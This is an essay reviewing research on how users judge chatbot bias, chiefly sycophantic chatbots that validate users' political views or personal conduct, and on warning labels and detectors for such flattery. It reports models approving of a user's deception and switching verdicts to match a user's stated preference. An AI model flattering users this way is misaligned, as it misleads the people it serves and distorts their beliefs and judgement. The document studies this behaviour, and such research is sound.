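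### Why disagreement looks like bias

People might see more bias in everyone else than in themselves, or they might see it mainly in those who disagree with them. Only the second would make an agreeable chatbot look fairer than a disagreeable one. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross describe two studies that help distinguish the two possibilities.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Ross, Pronin and Lin showed people five positions on American policy towards Afghanistan, ranging from all-out war on terrorism to relying entirely on diplomacy. Participants chose the one closest to their own. Half then rated what had influenced their own view, and the other half rated what had influenced other people with the same view. The list included good reasons, such as logic and knowledge of the region, and sources of bias, such as wishful thinking and ideological rigidity. The second group rated people who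 shared their position as about as objective as the first group rated themselves. Participants saw more bias and fewer good reasons in people who held the position they found next most acceptable, and the most bias in people who held the one they found least acceptable.

In the other study, Ross, McGuire and Minson had Stanford students read an anonymous student's views on ten issues, including abortion and capital punishment. The more readers disagreed with the writer, the fewer good reasons they thought the writer had (a correlation of −0.58). Disagreement was much more weakly related to how much bias they saw in the writer (0.18).

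If people treat chatbots the same way, a developer who only asks whether an answer was biased will miss part of the effect of its stance. David might give an answer in favour of stricter gun laws a low mark for reasoning instead of calling it biased, and the developer could mistake that mark for a neutral judgement of quality.

People also judge the effect of a person's background differently depending on whether they share it. Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross asked Arab and Jewish students about the Middle East conflict, and white and minority students about affirmative action. Participants thought people in their own group gained more insight into the issue from their background, and were less biased by it, than people in the other group. David may think owning a gun has taught him how gun laws work in practice, while Maria may think it gives him a reason to oppose them.

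In *When disagreement gets ugly* (2008), Kennedy and Pronin also found that people see those who disagree with them as biased. Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases* adds that the more participants disagreed with someone, the more biased they thought that person was. Participants who saw more bias in their opponents also took a more confrontational approach to them. To test whether perceiving bias contributed to this, Kennedy and Pronin prompted some people to see their adversaries as biased, and these people responded with more conflict. Partisans may also overestimate how much they disagree. In *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (1995), Robinson, Keltner and colleagues found that people on opposite sides of the abortion debate often thought the two sides saw the issue more differently than they did.

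### Influence on other people

Similarly, people tend to think that the media influence others more than themselves. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this the *third-person effect* in 1983. It fits Gunther's view that partisans object to a newspaper story because of its reach.

People may not notice how much an AI system influences them, either. In the experiments in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants worked with several algorithms, including an accurate one and a biased one. They said the accurate one had influenced them more, but the biased one had increased their bias as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy. This does not show that they would have expected other people to be more affected. But users who think a chatbot has had little effect on them may see no need to check its answers for bias.

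### Whether people are wrong about themselves

More intelligent people do not seem to have smaller blind spots. In 2012 West, Meserve and Stanovich found that people who did better on several measures of ability and thinking style had slightly larger ones. In 2015 Scopelliti and colleagues found no relation with verbal test scores, but people with higher mathematics scores had slightly smaller blind spots. Both teams relied on self-reported test scores, and the two teams asked about different kinds of bias.

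Mandel and colleagues gave people a short ability test in two experiments. Higher scorers had somewhat larger blind spots in both, with a correlation of 0.20 each time. To check whether these participants really were less biased and knew it, the researchers used tasks in one experiment that measured six of the biases directly. Higher scorers did show less of three of them, but this did not account for their larger blind spots. Hiring annotators for their intelligence would probably not solve the problem.

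A more serious objection is that some of the blind spot may come from how researchers ask about it. In a typical study, participants read that people tend to behave in a certain way, then rate how much the average person does so and how much they do so themselves. When they rate the average person, they may simply repeat what they have just read. The description doesn't mention them personally, so they are freer to decide how to rate themselves. In the two experiments by Mandel and colleagues, 74% and 78% of participants rated the average respondent above the midpoint of the bias scale, but only 50% and 62% rated themselves above it. Ratings of the average respondent also varied less across participants than self-ratings did.

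These results fit the objection but don't establish it. The same pattern would appear if people really believed others were more biased and knew more about their own habits than about the average person's. Changing only the wording would be a better test. After their first survey, Pronin and colleagues had changed "people" to "some people" to avoid this problem. The blind spot was smaller in the second survey but did not disappear. They had also changed the comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from the wording.

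The objection applies less to the study of views on Afghanistan. As Pronin, Gilovich and Ross describe it, participants rated the same list of influences for each position, and nothing suggested that the supporters of any position were especially biased. The evidence that disagreement makes people look biased is therefore stronger than the evidence that people generally think they are less biased than average. Disagreement also matters more when people judge AI answers.

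Even when people clearly claim to be less biased than others, it can be hard to tell whether they are misjudging themselves or other people. Epley and Dunning asked students how many flowers they and others would buy for charity. The students were roughly right about the others but too optimistic about themselves. Miller and Ratner, by contrast, found that participants overestimated how much a payment would affect other people's willingness to give blood.

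Sometimes people are right to think they are less biased. Someone who has read RAND's review of the research may judge an answer about gun laws more fairly than someone who hasn't. Logic also limits how much bias people can admit to. If Maria knew her view of gun laws was distorted, and knew what the undistorted view would be, she would presumably adopt that view. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross concede that this makes their claim nearly a tautology. To show that Maria is mistaken, a researcher needs something besides her opinion of herself, such as a randomly assigned test score or the same answer shown to her and to David.

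### When an algorithm copies its user

A chatbot that repeats Maria's view should seem fair to her for the same reasons her own view does. She thinks her view reflects the facts, expects a neutral observer to share it, and tends to assume that anyone who holds it has good reasons. But people do not always approve of a machine that copies them.

In *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024), Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge had people make decisions that their biases about race, gender or age could affect. Participants saw more bias in the decisions of an algorithm trained on their choices than in their own decisions, even when the two were identical. They saw as much bias in the algorithm's decisions as in other people's. The effect was strongest among those most prone to the bias blind spot.

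In *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, Morewedge (2024) explains that the researchers sometimes showed participants their own ratings but said an algorithm had made them. The effect remained even when participants could earn a bonus for matching another participant's judgements of bias. He attributes the effect to the introspection illusion. When people examine their own decisions, they look for conscious prejudice and don't find any. They can't search an algorithm's thoughts, so they have to look at its decisions.

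This seems to conflict with the experiments of Rathje, Ye and colleagues, whose participants thought validating chatbots were unbiased. One difference is that Morewedge and his co-authors told people which bias to look for. Another is that most people think it is wrong to let race affect such a decision, so they object when they recognise its influence. When Morewedge's team asked about factors people consider legitimate, such as user reviews, participants saw no more influence on the algorithm than on themselves.

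Maria considers the evidence that gun laws save lives a legitimate reason, so she has little cause to object when a chatbot repeats it. If the same chatbot had learned from her ratings to mark down essays by people with foreign names, she might well notice and complain. The experiments did not test political opinions, so this is only a likely explanation of the difference. If it is correct, the same rater could be good at spotting racial bias in a model but bad at spotting a political slant she shares.

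## Experiments with chatbots that agree or disagree with the user

A chatbot can adjust its answers to a user's beliefs, so researchers can compare how people judge it when it agrees with them and when it disagrees. Most researchers have asked whether people liked the chatbot, trusted it or wanted to use it again, and few have asked directly whether it was biased. Those ratings are not a safe substitute for asking about bias, since some readers in the byline experiments thought a machine was less biased than a journalist but still trusted it less.

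### Chatbots that discuss politics

The most direct test is *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint by Rathje, Ye and colleagues. Participants viewed validating chatbots as unbiased and challenging ones as highly biased. Hedrih (2026) describes how the preprint's three experiments worked in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*.

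In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most discussed gun control with a validating version, a challenging version or one with no special instructions, while a control group talked about owning dogs and cats. The researchers told the challenging version to question participants' views and to open them up to other perspectives. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used the newer GPT-5 and switched the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. It dropped the version with no special instructions and split the validating and challenging versions into those that supplied facts and those that only validated or only disagreed.

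People consistently preferred the validating chatbots to the challenging ones, and chose them when they could. Tech Policy Press reports that people's attitudes became 2.68 percentage points more extreme after a conversation with a validating chatbot, and 2.28 points less extreme after one with a challenging chatbot. Certainty rose by 4.04 points after validation. In the third experiment, the two kinds of chatbot had different effects on extremity only when they supplied facts, whereas people's enjoyment depended on whether the chatbot validated them. The validating chatbots therefore seem to have made attitudes more extreme mainly through the selection of facts they presented.

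### Why the difference matters more than either verdict

Participants applied a stricter standard of bias to the chatbot that disagreed with them. They had good reason to call both kinds of chatbot biased, because the researchers had told each one how to treat the participant's view before it received any argument for that view. If participants had called neither biased, they would have been bad at noticing slant, but their ratings would not have favoured one kind of chatbot over the other.

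People saw bias in only one kind of chatbot, and the make-up of the sample rules out the explanation that the usual arguments for gun control were more slanted than those against it. Hedrih notes that the researchers kept the numbers of Democrats and Republicans in each experiment fairly even. The validating chatbots would therefore have argued for gun control with some people and against it with others, and so would the challenging ones. More slanted arguments for gun control would have made both kinds seem more biased.

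Maria could reply that her chatbot agreed with her because she is right, and the research does support her on some questions about gun laws. But David could say the same about a chatbot that told him the opposite. If they disagree about facts, at least one of them has mistaken agreement for fairness. A chatbot also isn't impartial about values if it adopts those of whichever user it is talking to.

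The two instructions were not exact opposites. A chatbot told to open someone up to other perspectives may give a fuller picture than one told to affirm what the person already thinks. If so, the challenging chatbots would have measured as less slanted, and the participants' judgments would be even harder to defend.

The word "biased" may also have meant something narrower to participants than to researchers. Someone who says that a chatbot wasn't biased may mean only that it wasn't biased against them. The labels "unbiased" and "highly biased" describe only the amount of bias, not its direction. The hostile media experiments avoided this problem by using two-sided scales, on which people could report a slant in their own favour. On such a scale, some users might have admitted that the validating chatbot leaned their way.

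How a developer should interpret the ratings depends on whether people can tell that a chatbot leans their way. A better question would get them to report the lean if they notice it but don't think of it as bias, but no wording will help if they don't notice it.

### Tone, persuasion and contrariness

A chatbot that contradicts people can easily sound unfriendly, and people may call it biased when they merely found it unpleasant. It is difficult to design an experiment that avoids this problem. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, that helped novices find faults in machine-learning models. The researchers tried to control the tone of both, but when the chatbots answered questions that contained a misconception, a sentiment-classification program rated the less sycophantic chatbot's answers as less positive and more negative. It may be impossible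 for a chatbot to correct people in quite the same tone it uses to agree with them.

Tone can't fully explain perceived bias, though, because the students who watched the Beirut coverage all heard the same words in the same tone and still disagreed about which side the programmes favoured. An unfriendly tone may have widened the gap between the two kinds of chatbot, but a gap can appear without it. The third experiment by Rathje and colleagues could help explain perceived bias, because some of its chatbots gave facts when they disagreed and others didn't. Perceived bias might depend mostly on validation, as enjoyment did, or it might depend on the facts, which would mean people were reacting to the content.

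The challenging chatbots were also visibly trying to change people's minds, which tends to make people wary. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a 2025 study which found that people see chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them. This makes people less resistant when a chatbot presents views they don't share. So a chatbot can apparently disagree with people without seeming as biased as a person would, but it might lose that advantage if it keeps trying to persuade them.

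The validating chatbots also changed people's minds, by about as much as the disagreeing ones did. They moved people further in the direction they already leaned, which doesn't feel like persuasion. If participants judged a chatbot biased because it seemed to be trying to persuade them, they were relying on a sign that is easy to see only when a chatbot disagrees. This would explain why they applied a double standard, but it wouldn't make it fair.

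Another possible explanation is that participants correctly judged the challenging chatbots to be biased. The researchers had told these chatbots to question whatever the participant believed, and a chatbot that objects to everything soon becomes easy to recognize as biased. This probably explains part of the result, but not why participants judged the validating chatbots to be unbiased, since constant agreement was just as clear a sign of bias. People can attribute constant agreement to their own views being right rather than to bias in the chatbot.

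A chatbot with a fixed position would give a cleaner test. If it argued for stricter gun laws with everyone, it could not be a contrarian, and its tone and effort to persuade would be much the same for Maria as for David. Any difference between their ratings would then come mostly from their own views. Adding a chatbot that presented both sides would show whether agreement makes a chatbot seem fairer than a balanced one or disagreement makes it seem less fair.

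### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues tested what people think of chatbots that approve or disapprove of their conduct. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person in one of four conflicts taken from Reddit. Reddit users had judged that person to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with that person. Participants read either a reply that affirmed the person's conduct or one that agreed with the Reddit users. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The other used only the neutral style but told some participants that a human had written the reply.

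In the remaining experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participants' actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the opposite.

The table shows how much higher participants rated the sycophantic replies. They rated the two kinds of trust on scales from 0 to 7 and everything else on scales from 1 to 7.

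| Rating | Imagined conflict, varied tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varied author (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.61 |

People's opinions of their own conduct changed more than their opinions of the chatbot. After a sycophantic reply, they rated themselves as more in the right, by 2.07, 1.55 and 1.03 points in the three experiments, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. A warmer tone did not reliably change these judgements and had little effect on how people rated the replies. This is some evidence against tone as the main explanation, although the experiment compared warm and neutral wording, not polite and rude wording.

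People trusted the adviser more when they believed a human had written the reply, but sycophancy affected how they judged their own conduct just as much when they knew the adviser was an AI.

Quality, trust and willingness to return are all measures of approval. The experiment that varied the author came closer to measuring perceived bias, because it also included a question about how objective the adviser seemed. Sycophancy did more to convince people that they were in the right (an additional effect of 0.72) and to reduce their willingness to make amends (−0.52) when they thought the adviser was more objective. For example, when a chatbot takes Maria's side in a row with her sister, its approval would matter more to her if she thought it was impartial.

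However, the researchers did not assign people to see the adviser as objective. People might have called it objective because its reply had convinced them, rather than being convinced because they saw it as objective. The result therefore shows only a correlation with perceived objectivity, whereas Rathje and colleagues found that agreement makes an adviser seem objective about politics.

The experiments also had no neutral adviser. Cheng and colleagues list this as a limitation, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. The live chat compared a chatbot that always approved of the user's conduct with one that always condemned it, even in fairly ambiguous disputes. People might reasonably trust the condemning chatbot less. The imagined conflicts give better evidence, because the critical reply matched the judgement of a large group of readers with no stake in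 the matter. Participants still rated it lower than the reply that contradicted those readers.

### How often people call a sycophantic chatbot objective

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants wrote a few sentences about their impression of the AI after each conversation or reply. The researchers had GPT-4o check whether each reflection mentioned that the AI was objective, unbiased or neutral. According to the October 2025 preprint of their *Science* paper, 7% did in the sycophantic condition and 8% did in the other condition, a difference that could easily be chance. Given these figures, the *Science* paper's statement that participants "frequently" described sycophantic models as objective, fair or honest sounds too strong.

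The low figures, including the 7% for the sycophantic AI, count only people who called an AI objective without being asked. More people may have thought the sycophantic AI was objective, since most don't volunteer an opinion on every quality an adviser might have. The researchers call the analysis limited for this reason.

The count also mixes different kinds of praise. The instructions to GPT-4o listed not simply siding with the user as a form of objectivity. In one sample reflection, the writer praises an AI for not immediately taking their side. In another, the writer praises "helpful guidance free from bias" from an AI they found sympathetic. The total could therefore include both people who noticed that the chatbot had criticised them and people who didn't notice that it had flattered them.

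Stanford's article about the research, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), concludes that users could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable, because the two groups mentioned objectivity at equal rates. The equal rates don't establish this, since the groups could still have noticed very different things. In the same article, Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says that users know models flatter them but don't realise how the flattery affects them.

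Still, the equal rates are some evidence that the political result does not hold everywhere. If people generally saw disagreement as bias, they should have called the critical AI objective less often than the agreeable one. The count may be too crude to detect a difference. Or people may expect different things from a conversation about their own behaviour. David may want a chatbot to back him on gun laws, where he thinks the facts are on his side, but ask it about a quarrel because he is unsure whether he behaved well. A critical answer could then seem like the honest opinion he wanted.

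The wording of sycophantic replies can make them seem neutral. According to Stanford, the models rarely told users outright that they were right, and tended to use detached, academic language instead. One user asked whether it had been wrong to pretend to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The reply approved of the deception in language that reads like an analysis, beginning with "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire".

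Cheng and colleagues also found that the sycophantic chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, far less often than the critical one. This omission is a simple, measurable form of slant, but a user who knows only their own side of the story has little reason to notice it.

### Whether people want more agreement than they already get

People may prefer a validating chatbot to a challenging one because they like agreement or because they dislike objections. Comparing both with an unmodified chatbot helps separate these explanations.

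Naveed and Fain made this comparison with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, one was mildly sycophantic and one was strongly sycophantic. They randomly assigned each of 200 Americans to chat with one version about social media moderation, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics. They also ran each version through standard tests. The table shows some of the test results alongside the participants' ratings, which are on five-point scales and given as differences from the accuracy-first version.

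| Version | Told both parties to a conflict they were not at fault | Correct answers after repeated challenges | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 19% | 82% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 25% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 41% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 63% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The last three versions behaved very differently, but participants' ratings of them did not differ reliably. Only the accuracy-first version stood out, with lower ratings. People also trusted it about half a point less than the ordinary version. Its users lost some confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary version. People may not enjoy losing confidence, though on a disputed question it isn't necessarily a bad outcome.

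These results suggest that objecting lowers a chatbot's ratings more than extra agreement raises them. The evidence is not conclusive, partly because the ordinary version was already agreeable. Its answers matched the user's stated view between 72% and 80% of the time on three sets of questions, where a model that ignored the user's view would average 50%. Its average satisfaction rating was 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for another version to score higher. With about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed a difference of about a quarter of a point.

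Naveed and Fain can't say whether people disliked the accuracy-first version's disagreement or its manner. They had told it to be respectful, but also to correct users directly, skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point. A terse chatbot that agreed with people might also have been rated badly. The questionnaire included an item on whether the chatbot had "considered multiple perspectives fairly", which is close to a question about bias, but the paper reports results only for respect, satisfaction and trust. Those results measure approval, so they don't show whether people also found the accuracy-first version more biased.

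An experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, described in Lee's Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), is consistent with this. In it, 438 people discussed a relationship problem of their own with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its usual behaviour. People were more drawn to the validating chatbot, enjoyed it more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more developed messages. The ordinary model had similar effects to the validating one. These results concern liking and engagement, not perceived bias, but they show that people can enjoy a chatbot less and still think it helped them. A low rating for enjoyment therefore need not mean that they thought the chatbot was unfair.

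Ordinary chatbots seem to behave more like sycophantic ones on some subjects than on others. When Cheng and colleagues gave unmodified versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversations from their live chat, these models approved of users' actions about as often as the sycophantic chatbot did. But Tech Policy Press reports that unprompted GPT-4o did not make people's attitudes on gun control significantly more extreme, though the researchers had expected it to. An ordinary chatbot is therefore not a fixed, neutral baseline across experiments.

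*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared a baseline chatbot with a more sycophantic one across 30 tasks, and reportedly found that participants did not prefer the greater sycophancy. Weak instructions don't seem to explain this result. When the researchers had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate the chatbots' answers, the sycophantic instructions increased both agreement and flattery in every task. By these measures, the sycophantic chatbots were also more sycophantic than any of the other models in the comparison. Preference is different from perceived bias, but the result is consistent with that of Naveed and Fain. Both studies added agreement to a chatbot that was not hostile to the user, whereas the studies that found a strong preference for sycophancy compared it with a chatbot that opposed the user.

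Too much agreement can also make people trust a chatbot less. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), Sun and Wang found that sycophancy raised users' trust in a less friendly chatbot but lowered their trust in a friendly one, apparently because it seemed less genuine. This finding concerns trust, and a user could well doubt a chatbot's sincerity without thinking it was biased. But it does suggest that people sometimes look for a motive behind agreement, which the participants in the political experiments do not seem to have done.

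People may also choose a sycophantic chatbot for reasons unrelated to fairness. Ibrahim and colleagues followed users over several weeks and found that sycophantic AI consistently made them feel good in the moment, though it did not make them more intellectually humble. This finding concerns users' feelings rather than whether they thought the AI was biased. Maria might go back to a chatbot because it is pleasant to talk to, even if she suspected it of telling her what she wanted to hear. A developer who saw only that she came back could not tell whether she enjoyed the chatbot or believed it was fair.

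### Whether people notice the agreement

Users can't correct for a chatbot's sycophancy if they don't notice it. *Invisible Saboteurs* studied novices trying to fix a machine-learning model, who had a practical reason to notice because a chatbot that went along with their mistakes made the task harder. Those who used the more sycophantic chatbot were less likely to correct their misconceptions, yet most participants failed to recognise that it was too agreeable. The study was small, and it did not test whether people detect political or personal bias. But if people miss excessive agreement when it hinders a technical task, they are unlikely to notice it in a conversation about gun laws, where nothing visibly goes wrong.

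People seem to find it easier to judge other people's conversations than their own. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) had outside readers rate chatbots that were high or low in sycophancy. The readers rated the highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher in sycophancy, more than three times the average difference between opposing groups in Krismer's analysis of the hostile media effect. Among specific traits, the gap was largest for uncritical agreement (2.17) and fawning (1.85), and much smaller for how excited the chatbots seemed (0.46).

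The contrast with the novices resembles the finding that people see more bias in an algorithm's decisions than in their own identical ones. An outside reader who sees a chatbot tell David he is right about everything has no stake in whether he is right. David does, and the same messages look to him like correct statements. But the two studies also differ in other ways. The readers were answering questions about sycophancy, so they knew what to look for, while someone debugging a model is thinking about the model. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the person who had a conversation and a stranger who reads it the same questions.

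If users miss a chatbot's slant mainly because they aren't paying attention to it, warning them beforehand should help, and researchers have begun to test such warnings. But a warning may only make users more suspicious of chatbots that disagree with them if the problem is that they mistake agreement for accuracy.

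## Experiments that tell users a chatbot may be biased

Warning people about a bias takes little effort, and lawmakers in California and New York have considered warning labels to protect people, especially minors, from the social and psychological harms of AI. A warning could change how users rate a chatbot, how much they rely on it, or both. Researchers have found that ratings are easier to change than reliance.

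### A banner above the chat

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. As in the earlier live chat by Cheng and colleagues, the model had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. Everyone talked to this same sycophantic chatbot, and only the banner above the conversation varied:

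- One group saw no banner.
- One saw a plain label, which told them that the chatbot was AI and not human.
- One saw an agreement warning, which added: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- One saw a harm warning, which consisted of the agreement warning and a sentence about damage to people's relationships and well-being.

The plain label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The table shows how much, in standard deviations, the other two banners changed people's answers compared with no banner. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

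| Measure | Agreement warning | Harm warning |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

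The question about objectivity comes closest to measuring perceived bias. People who saw a warning banner rated the chatbot as slightly less objective, which is the right direction because it had been instructed to take the user's side. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 54% of people who saw no banner rated the chatbot as more objective than the average person who saw a warning did. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

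Even this small change is hard to interpret, because participants saw the warning banner throughout the conversation before rating how objective the chatbot had seemed. Some may have read its replies more critically. Others may have found every reply convincing but rated the chatbot less objective because they had read in the banner that it flatters people.

The experiment also can't show whether the warning closed the perception gap, because nobody talked to a chatbot that disagreed with them. Suppose Maria sees the agreement warning above two chatbots, one that takes her side against her sister and one that doesn't. If she lowers her fairness rating of both by the same amount, she has become more suspicious of chatbots but still thinks the agreeable one is fairer.

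### Whether the advice kept its influence

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not make them less susceptible to its advice. Their figures support a slightly weaker claim. Before the experiment, they set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect of interest and decided that a warning would count as having failed if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement that large. By this rule, the harm warning failed to make people more willing to make amends, because the interval's upper limit was 0.09. But for people's belief that they were in the right, the intervals for both warnings include improvements of more than 0.15, so a small but worthwhile benefit remains possible.

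The harm warning's estimated effect on people's belief that they were right (−0.09) is almost as large as its effect on perceived objectivity (−0.11). Only the effect on objectivity is statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the two effects differ. Moral trust fell about twice as much as people's belief that they were right, which is more convincing evidence that the warning changed how people saw the chatbot more than how it influenced them.

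It is also unclear how much influence the warnings had to remove, because participants rated their own conduct only after the conversation and there was no neutral chatbot for comparison. If Maria already believed that she had treated her sister well, she could ignore everything the chatbot told her and still rate her conduct highly. In the earlier live chat, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot thought they were more in the right than people who talked to a condemning one did, but some of that difference may have come from the condemning chatbot lowering people's opinion of themselves.

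Political conversations are a better test, because researchers have measured people's certainty before and after them and found that validation raised it. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju (2026) found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots cause in political discussions.

A demonstration might do more than a written label. For example, developers could show users a video of the same chatbot agreeing with both sides of a quarrel. Maria would then know that a chatbot can tell both sisters they are right, but she would still have to work out whether it had flattered her.

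Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why a warning might change people's opinions of a chatbot but little else. Flattery may work through feelings. Neither warning made people feel noticeably less understood, validated or cared for, and earlier research on flattery between people found that it can affect behaviour even when the person being flattered knows it is insincere. People may also think the warning applies to other users, which would be consistent with the third-person effect. Or a label may make them wrongly believe they understand how the chatbot works, which can lead them to rely on it more.

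### A warning that did weaken a chatbot's influence

A different kind of warning has had a clear effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on a question such as whether rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to persuade them of the economists' view without making up evidence.

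Before the conversation, one group saw no message. Another read a general caution that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them, and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. One of these groups saw a stronger version, which added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats, and Democrats read about his million-dollar gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

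People's agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 when they received no message. It fell by 0.93 points after the lighter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. The share who completely reversed their view was 34.4% without a message and 22.1% after the stronger warning. The general caution made no detectable difference.

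Both partisan warnings made Democrats and Republicans more likely to think that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. The model and its instructions were the same for everyone, and the researchers used only real photographs and true statements about Altman. People can therefore come to see the same model as biased in opposite directions, depending on which facts they hear about the company behind it. Public surveys about a model's political slant may partly measure what people have read about its owner.

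If the economists are right, the warnings also made people less accurate, because people resisted corrections they would otherwise have accepted. A warning about bias helps only if it makes people distrust the answers they should distrust.

### Why a warning of hostility may work better than a warning of flattery

People who are told that a chatbot favours the other side gain a reason to reject arguments they already want to reject. If David opposes gun control and reads that a chatbot leans towards it, for example, he can dismiss the chatbot's arguments as biased. To heed a warning that the chatbot flatters him, he would have to doubt arguments he likes.

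The conversations that DiGiuseppe and Robison collected fit this explanation. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT. They showed little sign of giving up on the conversation or dismissing its evidence, which we would expect if they had decided that a biased source wasn't worth their time.

People may also call an AI biased when they have other reasons to resist persuasion. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined how people explained the success or failure of an AI that tried to talk them out of conspiracy beliefs. Complaints from those it failed to persuade included thin evidence, untrustworthiness and a lack of objectivity. Criticisms came from 22% of the people whose belief fell by 20 points or less, and from 6% of those whose belief fell further. The researchers collected these explanations after the conversations, so a low opinion of the AI may have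 helped people keep their belief, or they may have criticized the AI because they had kept it.

The effect of a successful warning also depends on whether the chatbot argues against the user or agrees with him. If David disregards a chatbot that argues against him, he goes back to his original opinion, and the researchers see that it persuaded him less. If he disregards one that agrees with him, he goes back to the same opinion and loses at most the extra confidence the chatbot gave him. To become less sure than he was at the start, he would need an argument from the other side, which a warning doesn't contain.

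The partisan warnings worked and, unlike the general caution, named the direction of the bias. Naming a direction may be necessary, but it was not enough to change people's view of their own conduct. People who got the agreement warning were told that the chatbot might lean towards them, and that view still did not change.

The experiments compared here also differed in other ways. One was about economics and the other about personal quarrels, and only one measured opinions before the conversation as well as after it. The results are also closer than "worked" and "did not work" suggest. The partisan warnings changed opinions by 0.18 and 0.22 standard deviations, compared with an uncertain 0.08 or 0.09 for the warnings about flattery. A better experiment would use a chatbot that argues for stricter gun laws with everyone. Researchers could tell some supporters and some opponents of stricter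 laws that the chatbot leans towards gun control, and see whether the same true warning affects only the opponents.

### What a warned user could notice

A warning about flattery helps users only if they can recognize the flattery. People can often tell that a chatbot agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, participants' impressions of the agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots matched how each was designed to behave. People have a harder time telling whether the agreement was deserved, because that depends on what the chatbot would have told someone else.

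Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, looked for signs of sycophancy in the text alone. They asked 17 language models whether various everyday choices were good or bad, 30 times each, and kept the topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. They then asked again, this time mentioning that the user preferred the opposite. The models changed sides in 5% to 56% of their replies, depending on the model. Since the user had offered no new argument, the researchers could label each reversal as sycophantic.

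They then trained programs to recognise these reversals from the reply alone. The best program scored 70.1% on average, where guessing scores 50% and perfect detection 100%. Two general-purpose language models without special training for the task scored 59.0% and 53.6%. Jiang and colleagues had made the task difficult by forbidding replies that opened with any mention of the user's preference. But much political flattery may also lack such an opening, since an answer can leave out the best arguments against gun control without praising Maria.

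Unlike these programs, users know what they told the chatbot. But they don't have the 30 earlier answers the researchers used to see what the model would otherwise have said. Asking the same question in a new conversation, without giving an opinion, would get users closer to that evidence than any banner could.

### When readers judge replies written for someone else

People notice flattery much more easily when it is written to be obvious. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) used Gemini to help write five levels of replies to descriptions of conflicts at work and in private life. Critical replies questioned the user's view, neutral ones took no side, affirmative ones gave limited support, sycophantic ones took the user's side with praise, and "hyper-sycophantic" ones glorified the user's view.

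About 1,000 people read a series of these exchanges and rated the replies on a six-item scale of perceived sycophancy. The items included whether the AI was "just telling me what I wanted to hear" and whether it would have agreed even with someone clearly in the wrong. Answers to the six items were strongly correlated (a reliability of 0.94, where 1 is perfect). But the scale partly measures agreement itself, because one item is only about whether the reply matched the user's point of view, which would also be true of a fair reply to a user who was right.

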